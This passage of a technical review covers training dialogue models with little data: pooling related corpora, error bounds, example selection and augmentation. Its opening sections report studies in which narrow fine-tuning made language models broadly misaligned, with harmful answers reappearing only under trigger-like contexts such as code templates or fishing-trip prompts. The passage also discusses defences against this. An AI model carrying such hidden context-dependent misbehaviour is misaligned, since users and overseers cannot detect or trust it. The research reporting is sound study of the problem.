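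Few dialogue datasets contain sabotage, so the train assistant is unlikely to turn malicious. The case is relevant because the changed behaviour has so little in common with the training examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, which fits the constant shift in the cake models. Fine-tuning on customer-service dialogues in which the clerks are curt or conceal fees could plausibly carry that behaviour over to other subjects in the same way, though the experiments used far more extreme examples.

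Stopping early enough to avoid wider changes in behavior can leave a model incompletely trained on its task. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on either flawed or secure code and tested checkpoints every 10 steps. Before step 40, the two versions had begun to differ in the code they wrote, but their answers to general questions began to differ only after it. The ability to write flawed code kept improving after step 40.

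### When benign data hides the problem

Minder and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing general chat into the bad medical, financial and sports advice, but the misalignment persisted, with only a slight reduction for some subjects. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more troubling pattern when they mixed flawed-code examples with helpful chat replies in various proportions. They tested the models on the usual questions, with and without an instruction to write the answer inside a code template.

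| Share of flawed code in the training data | GPT-4o, usual questions | GPT-4o, code template | GPT-4.1, usual questions | GPT-4.1, code template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A model trained on 90% flawed code and 10% ordinary chat answers the usual questions almost normally. But the harmful answers return when the prompt resembles the training data, and cutting the flawed code to 20% of the mixture barely reduces them in GPT-4o. The models had learned to behave differently in different contexts. Training on the flawed code first and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples left the same weakness.

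Dubiński and colleagues also tried a mixture in which both parts had the same form. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared mixing with other defences in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Adding randomly chosen instruction data did not stop the model from learning its new task, but it reduced misalignment only moderately and made the answers less coherent, especially in large amounts. Incoherence tended to rise when the replies in the added data did not come from the model itself, which may also help explain why adding chat data worsened some of the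 chat replies in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Choosing which examples to add worked better. Kaczér and colleagues computed the loss on each candidate example under the normal model and several deliberately misaligned ones, then kept the examples on which the misaligned models had the highest loss relative to the normal model. They also discarded refusals, which had made the model's general answers less coherent. The two steps together gave the best overall result of all the defences they tried.

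They also tested a newer method related to weight decay toward the pretrained weights, which penalises the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' output probabilities on the training examples. This addresses He and Liu's objection that closeness in weights doesn't guarantee closeness in behaviour, and it prevented most emergent misalignment. However, it also made the model learn poorly on an arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. The penalty discourages wanted and unwanted changes alike, whereas mixed-in text leaves the model free to change on the target task.

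Mixing in general web text does little to stop a model from writing "Cambridge" during a train booking, because such text contains few train bookings. An assistant fine-tuned on MultiWOZ and web text might discuss films normally but still offer a foreign railway's customers trains to Cambridge, because their conversations resemble the MultiWOZ dialogues.

Adding examples closer to the target data supplies the missing contrast, but it doesn't always weaken a habit. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user called Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with a name that has been out of use since the nineteenth century. The model then wrote like a person of that century in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael. When they added to the training data 20,000 requests from users called James and Alice, answered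 with bird names still in use, the figure for Michael rose to 71.9% and stayed low for other names.

Their explanation is that the 600 examples always combine Michael with birds, so nothing in the data shows which of the two goes with the old-fashioned style, and the model mostly ties the style to the bird task. The added examples have the same task without the style, which leaves Michael as the distinguishing feature. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect without removing it. By the same reasoning, adding train bookings from other cities should tie the Cambridge habit to whatever sets the Cambridge dialogues apart. The habit will not carry over to the foreign railway if the distinguishing feature is the name of the tourist office, but it will if the feature is the developer's prompt format and the railway uses the same format.

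## When does adding related dialogue corpora help?

A related corpus is a collection of conversations similar to the target dataset but gathered for another purpose or place, such as train bookings from other cities. These bookings give the model many more examples of how travellers phrase requests and how clerks answer them, but they also contain names, habits and frequencies that are wrong for the target use. Whether adding them helps depends mainly on how much target data the developer already has and how different the two collections are.

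### One rate, two railways

Suppose a railway wants to know what share of its travellers ask for a return ticket. The true share is 0.30, but the railway has recorded only 100 conversations. Another railway offers 1,000 conversations, and the share among its travellers is 0.40.

An estimate from the 100 conversations is right on average but varies with which travellers happened to call. Its mean squared error is 0.30 × 0.70 / 100, or 0.0021, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4.6 percentage points. An estimate from the other railway's conversations hardly varies (0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 = 0.00024), but it is centred on the wrong share, and the gap of 0.10 adds a squared bias of 0.01. If the railway has n conversations of its own and gives the outside estimate a weight of w, the error of the combined estimate is

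$$(1-w)^2\,\frac{0.21}{n}+w^2\,(0.01+0.00024)$$

Plain pooling weights every conversation equally. With 100 target conversations and 1,000 outside ones, the outside corpus gets 91% of the weight instead of the best weight of 17%, and the error is four times as large as it would be without the outside corpus.

| Target conversations | Error, target data only | Error, plain pooling | Best weight on the outside corpus | Error with the best weight |
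|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0210 | 0.0100 | 67% | 0.0069 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.0085 | 17% | 0.0017 |
| 1,000 | 0.00021 | 0.0026 | 2% | 0.00021 |

With 10 target conversations, even plain pooling halves the error. With 1,000, the best possible gain is about 2%, and plain pooling makes the error 12 times as large.

Whether pooling helps depends as much on the gap between the two railways' shares as on the amount of data. If the other railway's share were 0.32, pooling its conversations with 100 target conversations would cut the squared error from 0.0021 to 0.0005. Pooling stops reducing the error when the gap reaches about 5 percentage points, roughly the typical error of an estimate from the target conversations alone.

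The general rule is short. If v is the error of the target estimate and B the error of the outside one, including its bias, then the best weight and the resulting error are

$$w^*=\frac{v}{v+B},\qquad \text{error}=(1-w^*)\,v$$

Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derive the same result for estimating many averages at once. Since w* is above zero, outside data with the best weight always lowers the expected error, however different the data are. But w* depends on the gap between the two sources, which a developer doesn't know. They found a nearly optimal weight by testing several on held-out target examples. They also trained neural networks to judge whether film reviews were positive, using reviews from one website as target data and from another as outside data. Adding more outside reviews without weighting sometimes made the networks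 worse, while with the best weight the error kept falling.

A dialogue model learns many probabilities at once. Dialogues from another city give a badly wrong estimate of how likely a traveller is to be going to Cambridge, but their estimate of how likely the clerk is to ask for the travel day next may be almost exactly right. A single weight for the whole added corpus has to be a compromise between the two.

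### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a more general result for classifiers that choose between two labels. The developer has m labelled examples, a share β of them from the target domain, and trains with weight α on the target examples and 1 − α on the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on the target domain satisfies

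$$\varepsilon_T(\hat h)\le \varepsilon_T(h_T^*)+4\sqrt{\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{1-\beta}}\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2(m+1))+2\log(8/\delta)}{m}}$$
$$\qquad+\,2(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac12\hat d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(8/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda\right)$$

The left side is the target error of the trained classifier, and ε_T(h*_T) is the target error of the best classifier of the same type. The rest of the first line is the extra error that comes from having few examples. It shrinks as m grows and rises with d, the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that this type of classifier can label in every possible way. The first square root equals 1 when every example counts equally (α = β). With 100 target examples out of 1,100, it rises to 3.3 if the developer ignores the outside data (α = 1).

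The second line accounts for the error from using data from another domain, so it disappears when α = 1. Two classifiers of this type may disagree more often in one domain than in the other, and the distance d̂ is twice the largest such gap over all pairs. Developers can estimate it from m′ unlabelled examples per domain, and the square root beside it covers the uncertainty in that estimate. Ben-David and colleagues approximated the distance by training a classifier to tell which domain a text came from. If the classifier can do this easily, the domains are far apart.

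The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on both domains. It is large when the two datasets label the same thing differently, as individual MultiWOZ clerks did with their own suggestions, a difference that unlabelled text would not show.

Ben-David and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews, using clothing as the target domain and other products, such as books and kitchenware, as outside data. For simple classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and an estimated distance of 0.715 between domains, the bound is lowest with all the weight on the target data once there are about 3,130 target reviews, no matter how many outside reviews are available. With 1,000 reviews from each domain, the best weight on the target data under their formula is about 72%. The measured errors followed similarly shaped curves, and the weight that minimised the bound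 also gave a low error.

This threshold seems to contradict the result that the best-weighted outside data always help because the two calculations treat bias differently. In the bound, the bias term grows in proportion to the weight on the outside data, so even a small weight can add more error than it removes. The other calculation uses squared bias, which grows with the square of the weight, so a very small weight adds almost no error. The two results agree in practice, since a gain of 2% is rarely worth the trouble of collecting another corpus.

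The bound gives no usable number for a model like GPT-2, which can fit far more patterns than a dialogue dataset has examples. Ben-David and colleagues had too little data for the bound's value to mean much even for the review classifiers. It also covers only binary classification, not generating replies.

### Four corpora and one GPT-2

Xing, Cai and colleagues (2022) ran the most detailed experiment on mixing conversation corpora, in *Balancing Multi-Domain Corpora Learning for Open-Domain Response Generation*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on PersonaChat, in which crowd workers chat while playing invented characters. The model reached a perplexity of 19.6 on PersonaChat's test set, 159.6 on tweets, 264.7 on technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and 478.8 on film subtitles. When an Ubuntu user asked the model what it was going to do on the remote system, it replied that it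 was going to be a pilot and fly planes.

Xing and colleagues take these scores as a sign that fine-tuning on one corpus makes a model overfit to it and do worse on others. But they did not measure GPT-2 on the other corpora before fine-tuning, so the scores don't show how much worse it became. It may have been poor at Ubuntu chats from the start. They have better evidence from an LSTM, an older type of network, which they first trained on the other three corpora. They report that its performance on all three dropped greatly after fine-tuning on PersonaChat.

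They then trained GPT-2 on all four corpora, with 250,000 pairs of a remark and its reply from each, in several ways:

- Concatenation places the corpora one after another, with PersonaChat last. The model ends up favouring the last one.
- Interleaving takes one pair from each corpus, shuffles the four, and repeats, so that the model trains on all the corpora evenly throughout.
- Corpus labels add a learned list of numbers for each corpus to the representation of every word in the reply. The developer has to supply the label during use as well.
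- The word-weighted loss multiplies the loss on each word by a number that is high if the word is typical of its corpus.

The last method computes the weight from relative word frequencies. For a word w in corpus d, it subtracts the frequency of the rarest word in d from the frequency of w, divides the result by the sum of the same quantity over all four corpora, and rescales so that the highest value in each corpus is 1. In the Ubuntu chats, "upgrade" has a weight of 0.956, "i" has 0.208 and "music" has 0.048. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.1, the ordinary loss is 2.30 for all three, while the weighted losses are 2.20, 0.48 and 0.11.

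Xing and colleagues scored the replies by removing common words such as "the" and computing an F1 score, which combines the share of the reply's words that occur in the human reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. The F1 scores are in thousandths, so even the best system's replies had little overlap with the references. Three judges also compared the six models' replies to 400 remarks. They gave the most relevant reply to each remark a 3, the least relevant a 1 and the others a 2.

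| Training of GPT-2 | F1, Ubuntu | F1, PersonaChat | F1, all four | Human rating, PersonaChat | Human rating, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat only | 15.5 | 58.8 | 24.7 | 2.09 | 1.56 |
| Concatenation | 22.4 | 56.3 | 27.1 | 2.16 | 1.78 |
| Interleaving | 44.3 | 57.6 | 36.1 | 2.24 | 2.09 |
| Corpus labels | 45.0 | 59.0 | 36.7 | 2.24 | 2.19 |
| Word-weighted loss | 48.6 | 55.8 | 37.5 | 2.47 | 2.48 |

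A variant in which the model had to guess the corpus label scored 35.8 overall, slightly below plain interleaving. Most of the overall gain came from interleaving, which is also the simplest change. With the same million pairs of training data, interleaving reduced perplexity on the Ubuntu chats from 199.2 with concatenation to 28.1.

The PersonaChat columns matter most to a developer who cares about one target dataset. Adding three times as much outside data raised the F1 score there from 58.8 to 59.0 at best, and the word-weighted loss lowered it to 55.8. Perplexity improved from 19.6 to 18.9 with corpus labels but worsened to 23.4 with the weighted loss. This fits the railway example, because PersonaChat already has 250,000 pairs, which leaves outside data little to add. The experiment shows that one model can serve four uses, but it doesn't test whether outside data helps a developer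 with a thousand dialogues.

The human ratings for PersonaChat, however, rose from 2.09 to 2.47, possibly because the weighted loss discourages vague replies, which overlap with many references but don't answer any particular remark. A model's score also depends on the five replies next to its own, so a rise means that judges preferred its replies to the others'. Only about 100 of the remarks came from PersonaChat.

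Outside data can also add a bias that the target dataset lacks. After training on all four corpora with the weighted loss, the model responded to a tweet about Hillary Clinton with "She's a liar." The model trained only on PersonaChat said it wasn't sure what the tweet meant. A bank or a railway would probably prefer the second reply, although the first uses more Twitter vocabulary.

### Removing the words that differ

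If two corpora share sentence patterns but differ in names and subject matter, the developer can remove the names and subject words from the outside data. Liu, Nie and colleagues (2024) call their version AMD²G in *A Unified Data Augmentation Framework for Low-Resource Multi-Domain Dialogue Generation*. They used Chinese conversations about film, music, travel, medicine and online shopping, with 1,500 to 2,000 training conversations per subject.

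The method starts with a dictionary for each subject. A Chinese language model, TechGPT, extracts keywords from the conversations, and the researchers add specialist terms from the word lists of Chinese typing software. The dictionaries range from 1,006 entries for travel to 18,749 for medicine. A program then replaces every dictionary word or phrase in the conversations with a single placeholder, so "Do you know the movie Avatar" becomes "Do you know the" followed by a placeholder.

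The model first trains on the altered conversations from the four other subjects, then on the target subject's original conversations, which keep the real names. AuGPT, by contrast, uses placeholders in the target dataset. It also trains on related data (the Taskmaster and Schema-Guided Dialogue collections) before the target dataset.

Liu and colleagues tested four models, including Chinese versions of GPT-2 and BART, and averaged ten automatic scores for word overlap, variety and similarity of meaning. The table shows the average gain over training on the target conversations alone. The last column shows how many of the target subject's four-token sequences also occur in the other subjects after the dictionary words are removed.

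| Target subject | Gain from plain mixing of all five subjects | Gain from AMD²G | Shared four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 1.99 points | 3.59 points | 7.8% |
| Travel | 2.80 points | 3.58 points | 5.6% |
| Film | 1.03 points | 2.86 points | 5.4% |
| Online shopping | 0.76 points | 1.85 points | 2.3% |
| Medicine | 1.85 points | 2.69 points | 1.9% |

Plain mixing alone helped on average for every subject, unlike on PersonaChat, where the target dataset had more than a hundred times as many examples. Subjects that overlapped more with the others mostly gained more from AMD²G, although medicine gained more than its small overlap would suggest. Models trained with AMD²G on 40% of the target conversations did about as well as models trained on all of them without outside data.

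On online shopping, BART's average score rose from 29.14 to 31.28 with AMD²G, but almost nine tenths of that rise came from two measures of how varied the replies' wording was, and single-word overlap with the reference fell slightly. Each result also comes from one training run with a fixed random seed, so a gain of one or two points could be partly luck.

Outside data does better in human ratings than in automatic scores. Plain mixing lowered GPT-2's average automatic score on online shopping from 21.92 to 20.76, but annotators' relevance ratings, on a scale of 0 to 2, rose from 0.75 to 0.98, and to 1.04 with AMD²G. Much of the benefit may come from training on the target last, so that the final model fits the target's frequencies. Liu and colleagues did not test the same two stages with the real words left in the outside data, so their results don't show how much the placeholders add.

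Another way to transfer structure instead of wording is to give the model information about speech acts, which are what remarks do, such as asking, thanking or criticising. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) applies this to predicting whether a discussion will turn hostile. Of its three corpora, the GitHub discussions differ most from the others in wording and meaning. Even so, a model trained on only 300 to 500 GitHub examples scored 66.56% on Wikipedia discussions, almost the same as the best model trained on Wikipedia itself (66.94%). The difference between two corpora is therefore an incomplete guide to whether one will help with the other, since they may differ in features the task doesn't need.

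### When a related corpus does harm

Adding outside data can make a model worse at the target task, which is called negative transfer. Vendrame, Yusuf and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Speech and Text Training*, found a case in task-oriented dialogue, using a system that produces the dialogue state directly from a customer's speech. They trained it on a spoken version of MultiWOZ, with or without written conversations from SpokenWOZ, a similar collection of spoken bookings, and measured joint goal accuracy on both test sets.

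| Language model | MultiWOZ test, without SpokenWOZ text | MultiWOZ test, with it | SpokenWOZ test, without SpokenWOZ text | SpokenWOZ test, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 27.1% | 23.5% | 18.9% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 27.3% | 30.8% | 19.8% | 37.4% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 32.4% | 31.6% | 20.7% | 42.2% |

The added text helped the system with SpokenWOZ at every size, but the smallest model lost 3.6 points on MultiWOZ. The middle model gained 3.5 points and the largest lost 0.8, so larger models seem to do better, though not consistently. In the opposite direction, adding MultiWOZ text to SpokenWOZ speech changed accuracy on SpokenWOZ by less than a point at every size. The harm therefore depends on which corpus is the target, so a developer can't predict it from the similarity of the two corpora alone.

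The MultiWOZ test in this experiment is unusually hard because its dialogues are set in New York, while the training dialogues are set in Cambridge. Vendrame and colleagues used this difference to check what kind of overlap matters. A system trained on SpokenWOZ speech and MultiWOZ's Cambridge text reached 19.0% accuracy on MultiWOZ's validation dialogues. Adding text from the test dialogues, which are set in the same city as the validation dialogues, raised accuracy to 23.1%. Dialogues from another city can teach an assistant which details to record, but it learns place names mainly from dialogues about the same place.

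Adding more conversations of the same kind can also hurt. *ReSURE* (2025), a paper on a training method for multi-turn conversations, reports that adding examples from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, lowered performance under standard fine-tuning. The suggested causes are inconsistent style and conflicting answers, similar to the conflicting labels in MultiWOZ.

The 2025 thesis *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* notes in its review of earlier work that keeping some target examples in the mixture reduces the risk. This was not enough for the spoken MultiWOZ system, whose training data included the whole target training set.

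### Choosing the outside examples

Instead of weighting a whole corpus, a developer can pick the examples that seem most useful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, tested this on eight medical, financial, legal and psychological tasks. For each, they had 1,000 target examples and chose 9,000 more from a public collection of 1.8 million general questions with step-by-step answers. Their method, NTK-Selector, scores a pair of examples x and x′ by

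$$\Theta(x,x')=\bigl\langle\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta),\,\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)\bigr\rangle$$

Here f is the model's output, and the gradient ∇_θ f measures how the output would change with a small change in each parameter. The score works much like K in Ren and Sutherland's approximation, in that a high value means training on one example also changes the output for the other.

Comparing 1.8 million candidates in this way would be too slow, so the method first keeps the 36,000 whose internal representations are closest to those of the target examples. It then computes a gradient for each, using only the LoRA parameters, averages each candidate's score over the target examples, and takes the top 9,000. This takes about 31 hours on one GPU.

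| Training data | Llama-3-8B, average over eight tasks | Qwen3-8B, average over eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.9 | 73.5 |
| 1,000 target examples | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| The same, plus 9,000 random outside examples | 74.3 | 72.9 |
| The same, plus 9,000 selected outside examples | 76.6 | 78.6 |

Adding randomly chosen outside data helped Llama but hurt Qwen. Wang and colleagues suspect that stronger models are more sensitive to poor examples. On a test of questions about privacy policies, random data cut Qwen's score from 66.5 to 53.9. Data chosen by a selection method can also lower scores. On a test of financial sentiment, Qwen scored 80.1 originally, 65.2 with random data, and 60.3 with data chosen by LESS, an earlier selection method. With data chosen by NTK-Selector, it scored 85.3.

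As in the railway example, selected data helped less as the target dataset grew. On a financial news task, it raised the score by 14.0 points with 100 target examples (from 54.6 to 68.6) and by 3.7 points with 2,000 (from 70.9 to 74.6). The gain from the outside intent datasets also shrank as the target dataset grew. Adding more outside data brought diminishing returns too. With 1,000 target examples, the score was 71.9 with a total of 5,000 examples and 73.3 with 10,000, and it hardly improved further with 20,000.

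None of these tasks is a conversation, and all the outside answers include written reasoning, so part of the gain may come from practice in reasoning step by step. A booking assistant gives short replies and takes its facts from a database, so it would probably benefit little from that practice.

A cheaper way to select examples avoids computing a separate gradient for each candidate. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, start from an approximation for how much one training step on an outside example x lowers the loss ℓ on a target example z, where η is the learning rate:

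$$\ell(\theta,z)-\ell(\theta_x,z)\approx\eta\,\bigl\langle\nabla\ell(\theta,z),\nabla\ell(\theta,x)\bigr\rangle$$

Swapping x and z leaves the right side unchanged, so a training step on the target example lowers the loss on the outside example by about as much as a step on the outside example lowers the loss on the target example. The developer can therefore train briefly on the target examples, measure the loss on every outside example before and after, and keep the ones whose loss fell most. For the train assistant, this method might favour bus bookings from another country over restaurant chat from Cambridge, if fine-tuning on train bookings improves the model's predictions more for bus bookings.

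This selection method gave a lower test loss than its competitors in most cases, both in experiments with Llama-3-8B and three public instruction datasets and in others on finding names in text. However, the final model trained only on the selected examples, and the 1,024 target examples were used only to choose them. A developer with a small dialogue dataset would want to train on both that dataset and the selected examples. Test loss is also an imperfect measure of answer quality.

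Both methods favour outside examples that act like the target examples. If the target dataset has gaps, they may leave them open, because few target examples point toward the missing subject. *COMPASS* (2026), a method for adapting models to new languages, selects for the gaps instead. It groups all the examples by meaning and samples outside examples from each group k in proportion to

$$w_k=\frac{n_{\text{eval}}^k}{n_t^k+\epsilon}$$

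where n_eval is the number of examples in the group that represent real use, n_t is the number of target training examples in it, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a railway's logs contain 200 requests for refunds and 1,000 for bookings, while its training set has 5 refund dialogues and 500 about bookings. The ratios are about 40 and 2, so the method would draw roughly 20 outside refund dialogues for every outside booking dialogue. It always keeps the whole target dataset as well, so the railway's own booking dialogues would still teach the assistant how to sell a ticket.

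## Do paraphrases and machine-written dialogues help?

A developer who can't find a suitable related corpus can make new training examples from existing dialogues. A program can edit single words, paraphrase sentences or swap names, and a language model can write entire conversations. Any of these methods can multiply a small dataset within hours. The new examples help only if they contain something the model didn't learn in pretraining and their labels are still correct.

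### What each method changes

Word edits replace some words with synonyms, or insert, swap or delete words at random. In a newer version, a model such as BERT proposes words that fit the sentence. Back-translation rewords the whole sentence and usually keeps its meaning. Replacing slot values changes only details such as names and times. When a language model writes the dialogue, everything can change, including what the visitor wants.

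Lee, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic data augmentation for meaning maintenance on Task-Oriented Conversation*, applied several of these methods to the question "Before you do that can you confirm whether Kymmoy offers good views?" Kymmoy is a restaurant, so a system that tracks the dialogue state would train on this question with the label "restaurant name: Kymmoy".

| Method | New sentence | Effect on the label |
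|---|---|---|
| Back-translation through German | "Can you confirm in advance whether Kymmoy offers good prospects?" | Still correct, though the question has shifted |
| Back-translation through Russian | "Before you do, can you confirm that Kimmoy offers good views?" | The spelling no longer matches |
| Inserting words | "can you confirm first whether Mr Kymmoy offers good political views?" | The restaurant has become a person |
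| Replacing words | "Before you answer that can you confirm if this offers good value?" | The name is gone |
| Swapping the name | "Before you do that can you confirm whether Madera offers good views?" | Correct if the developer changes the label to Madera |

The sentence without a name is the most harmful example if it keeps the old label, because it trains a model to write "Kymmoy" when nobody has mentioned it. SimpleTOD made the same mistake with Cambridge.

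Some systems need a label on every word, such as a tag that marks "Kymmoy", the ninth word, as a name. After back-translation through German, the name is the seventh word, so the old tag falls on "good". *C2C-GenDA* (2020) rules out back-translation and paraphrasing for this kind of training because they provide labels only for whole sentences. *Simple is Better!* (2020) describes a swap that keeps the tags correct. A program can use the tags to find where a value such as "cheapest" begins and ends, then replace it with any other phrase that has the same tag in the data.

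Replacing a name in one turn of a dialogue can require changes in other turns. If the visitor now asks about Madera, the clerk can't answer about Kymmoy. *A Fast and Robust BERT-based Dialogue State Tracker for Schema-Guided Dialogue Dataset* (2020) describes updating the whole dialogue after each replacement. The method excluded conversations that cover several subjects because consistency was harder to maintain in them.

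### Word edits and back-translation

Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020), in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?*, tested word edits and back-translation on the pretrained models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They used six public datasets, none of them dialogue. Two were for classifying a sentence's sentiment, and the others were for judging whether a sentence is subjective, what type of question it asks, how similar two sentences are, and whether one sentence follows from another. They trained on 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 examples, or on each dataset's full training set of 3,900 to 8,700, and added between half and twice as many altered examples.

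For back-translation, they translated each sentence into German, produced six English versions, and kept the one that differed most from the original. They tried 30 combinations of settings for each method, trained 20 models with the best combination, and averaged the test scores of the ten that did best on validation data. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, with the better of the two methods. For comparison, it includes an earlier paper's results for word edits on two types of network that had not been pretrained.

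| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no pretraining | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |
| Convolutional network, no pretraining | +2.1 | – | +0.8 | – | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

Even these small gains overstate the benefit of augmentation, because it got twice as many tuning trials as plain training. Most of BERT's gains came from MNLI, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Without it, BERT's average gains would all be well below one point. For RoBERTa, plain training was significantly better in 28% of the comparisons.

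Longpre and colleagues think pretraining already provides the varied word choice and sentence structure that augmented sentences offer. To check this, they looked at film reviews that an LSTM could classify only after augmentation but RoBERTa could classify without it. A hundred such reviews contained 206 words that occurred nowhere else in the data, compared with an average of 116 for random samples of the same size. The CoCo experiments on MultiWOZ are consistent with this. Back-translating the users' sentences hardly lowered the scores of the systems tested, and training on such paraphrases can't teach much to a model that already handles them.

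Augmentation can help more with fewer than 500 examples. Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024), in *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, started from 5 to 100 examples per label and trained classifiers 267,300 times on six datasets, two of which contain user requests sorted by intent. They compared paraphrases by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with cheaper methods. In most cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the paraphrases and word insertion with BERT. The paraphrases had a clear advantage only with about 5 to 20 examples per label. Making 15 new versions of each example, at 100 examples per label, cost about $5 with paraphrasing and about $0.30 with word insertion.

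The researchers checked a tenth of the new sentences by hand. All of the language models' paraphrases kept their meaning and label, as did 98 to 99% of the back-translations. But about 80% of the back-translations were duplicates, so a dataset doubled in size by back-translation may contain few new sentences. Word insertion and replacement produced 95 to 97% valid examples, and most of the errors involved names. Such errors would matter more for a booking assistant than for an intent classifier.

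Back-translation did better in the competition Lee and colleagues entered, where a system has to find customer reviews that answer a visitor's question. A medium-sized model's exact-match accuracy rose from 37.3% to 41.1% with back-translation through German, 41.4% through Russian, and 43.9% with both. Korean did not help (37.0%). Lee and colleagues attribute this to Korean's different word order, but they also used a different translation system for it, so poorer translations could be the cause. A larger model reached 41.8% without augmentation and 49.6% with three sets of sentences in which RoBERTa had inserted or replaced words.

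This is the strongest evidence that generic rewording helps in dialogue, though it comes from single scores on one dataset. The same back-translations barely improved the system's written replies, whose BLEU score rose from 9.9 to 10.5. The results may also not carry over to other languages. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026) notes that translation systems and language models tend to produce worse text in languages with little training data.

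### Paraphrasing the answer

The experiments on classifiers vary the input and keep the label. A developer can instead vary the output, giving each input several acceptable answers. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) did this with 539 training examples in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*. Their inputs were soft prompts, lists of learned numbers that developers place before a text instead of a written instruction. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B to turn each soft prompt into an English instruction for the same task.

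Another language model wrote ten paraphrases of each target instruction and was prompted to keep every label, output format and required count. To check the paraphrases, the researchers gave Llama either an original instruction or one of its paraphrases and scored its answers against the correct ones with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. Answers to the originals scored 0.236 and answers to the paraphrases scored 0.269, so the rewording had not damaged the instructions.

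They then scored the fine-tuned model's own instructions in the same way on tasks it had not trained on. Its instructions led to a ROUGE-L of 0.12 without paraphrases and 0.18 with them. The difference is statistically significant, although the soft prompts themselves reach about 0.7.

The result fits the booking example, in which training on one recorded reply lowers the probability of equally good ones. Ten more wordings of each answer reduce the benefit of memorising any one of them. A developer could similarly have a language model reword "I booked the train" while keeping the train number and time. The result is for instructions, however, and the size of the gain for dialogue is unknown.

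### Replacing the names

Swapping slot values targets domain bias directly. In *OLISIA*, Jacqmin, Druart and colleagues (2023) used it in a contest on a spoken version of MultiWOZ. The organisers had replaced the hotel, restaurant and town names in the test dialogues with names absent from training. The researchers collected new names from OpenStreetMap, a public map database. For each training dialogue, a program drew a new value for every distinct name or time in the dialogue state, then replaced the old values with the new ones in the conversation. It replaced longer names first, because a restaurant's name can contain the name of a city.

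The program chose each name on the list with equal probability, so a model trained on the result can no longer lower its loss by learning that half of all trains go to Cambridge. It has to read the destination from the conversation.

The experiments used T5-Large, a pretrained model from 2019, fine-tuned with one change added to the training data at a time. The figures are joint goal accuracy on the three versions of the test set.

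| Training data | Synthetic voice | People reading the lines aloud | People reading paraphrases aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2% | 28.3% | 26.8% |
| New names and times | 40.2% | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| Plus simulated speech errors | 40.3% | 36.0% | 34.3% |
| Plus paraphrases | 37.3% | 33.9% | 31.5% |

Replacing the values raised the score by 6 to 8 points. The test measures the weakness that the replacement addresses, so the gain would probably be smaller on the original names. Adding paraphrases then lowered the score by 2 to 3 points, even on the test in which people had reworded the visitors' lines, where training on paraphrases should have helped most. The paraphrasing model had received the previous turn and the required dialogue state, but Jacqmin and colleagues suspect that it still produced sentences that didn't fit the labels or the conversation.

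Lee and colleagues also tried swapping hotel and restaurant names and found no benefit. They swapped names in only one of ten copies of the data, and finding the right review may depend less on memorised names than filling in a dialogue state does.

Correcting the labels can recover some of the accuracy lost to paraphrasing. In *Self-Training with Purpose Preserving Augmentation Improves Few-shot Generative Dialogue State Tracking* (2022), training on altered turns with their original labels gave an accuracy of 42.75%. When a second model relabelled the altered turns, accuracy rose to 44.09%.

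### Joining dialogues together

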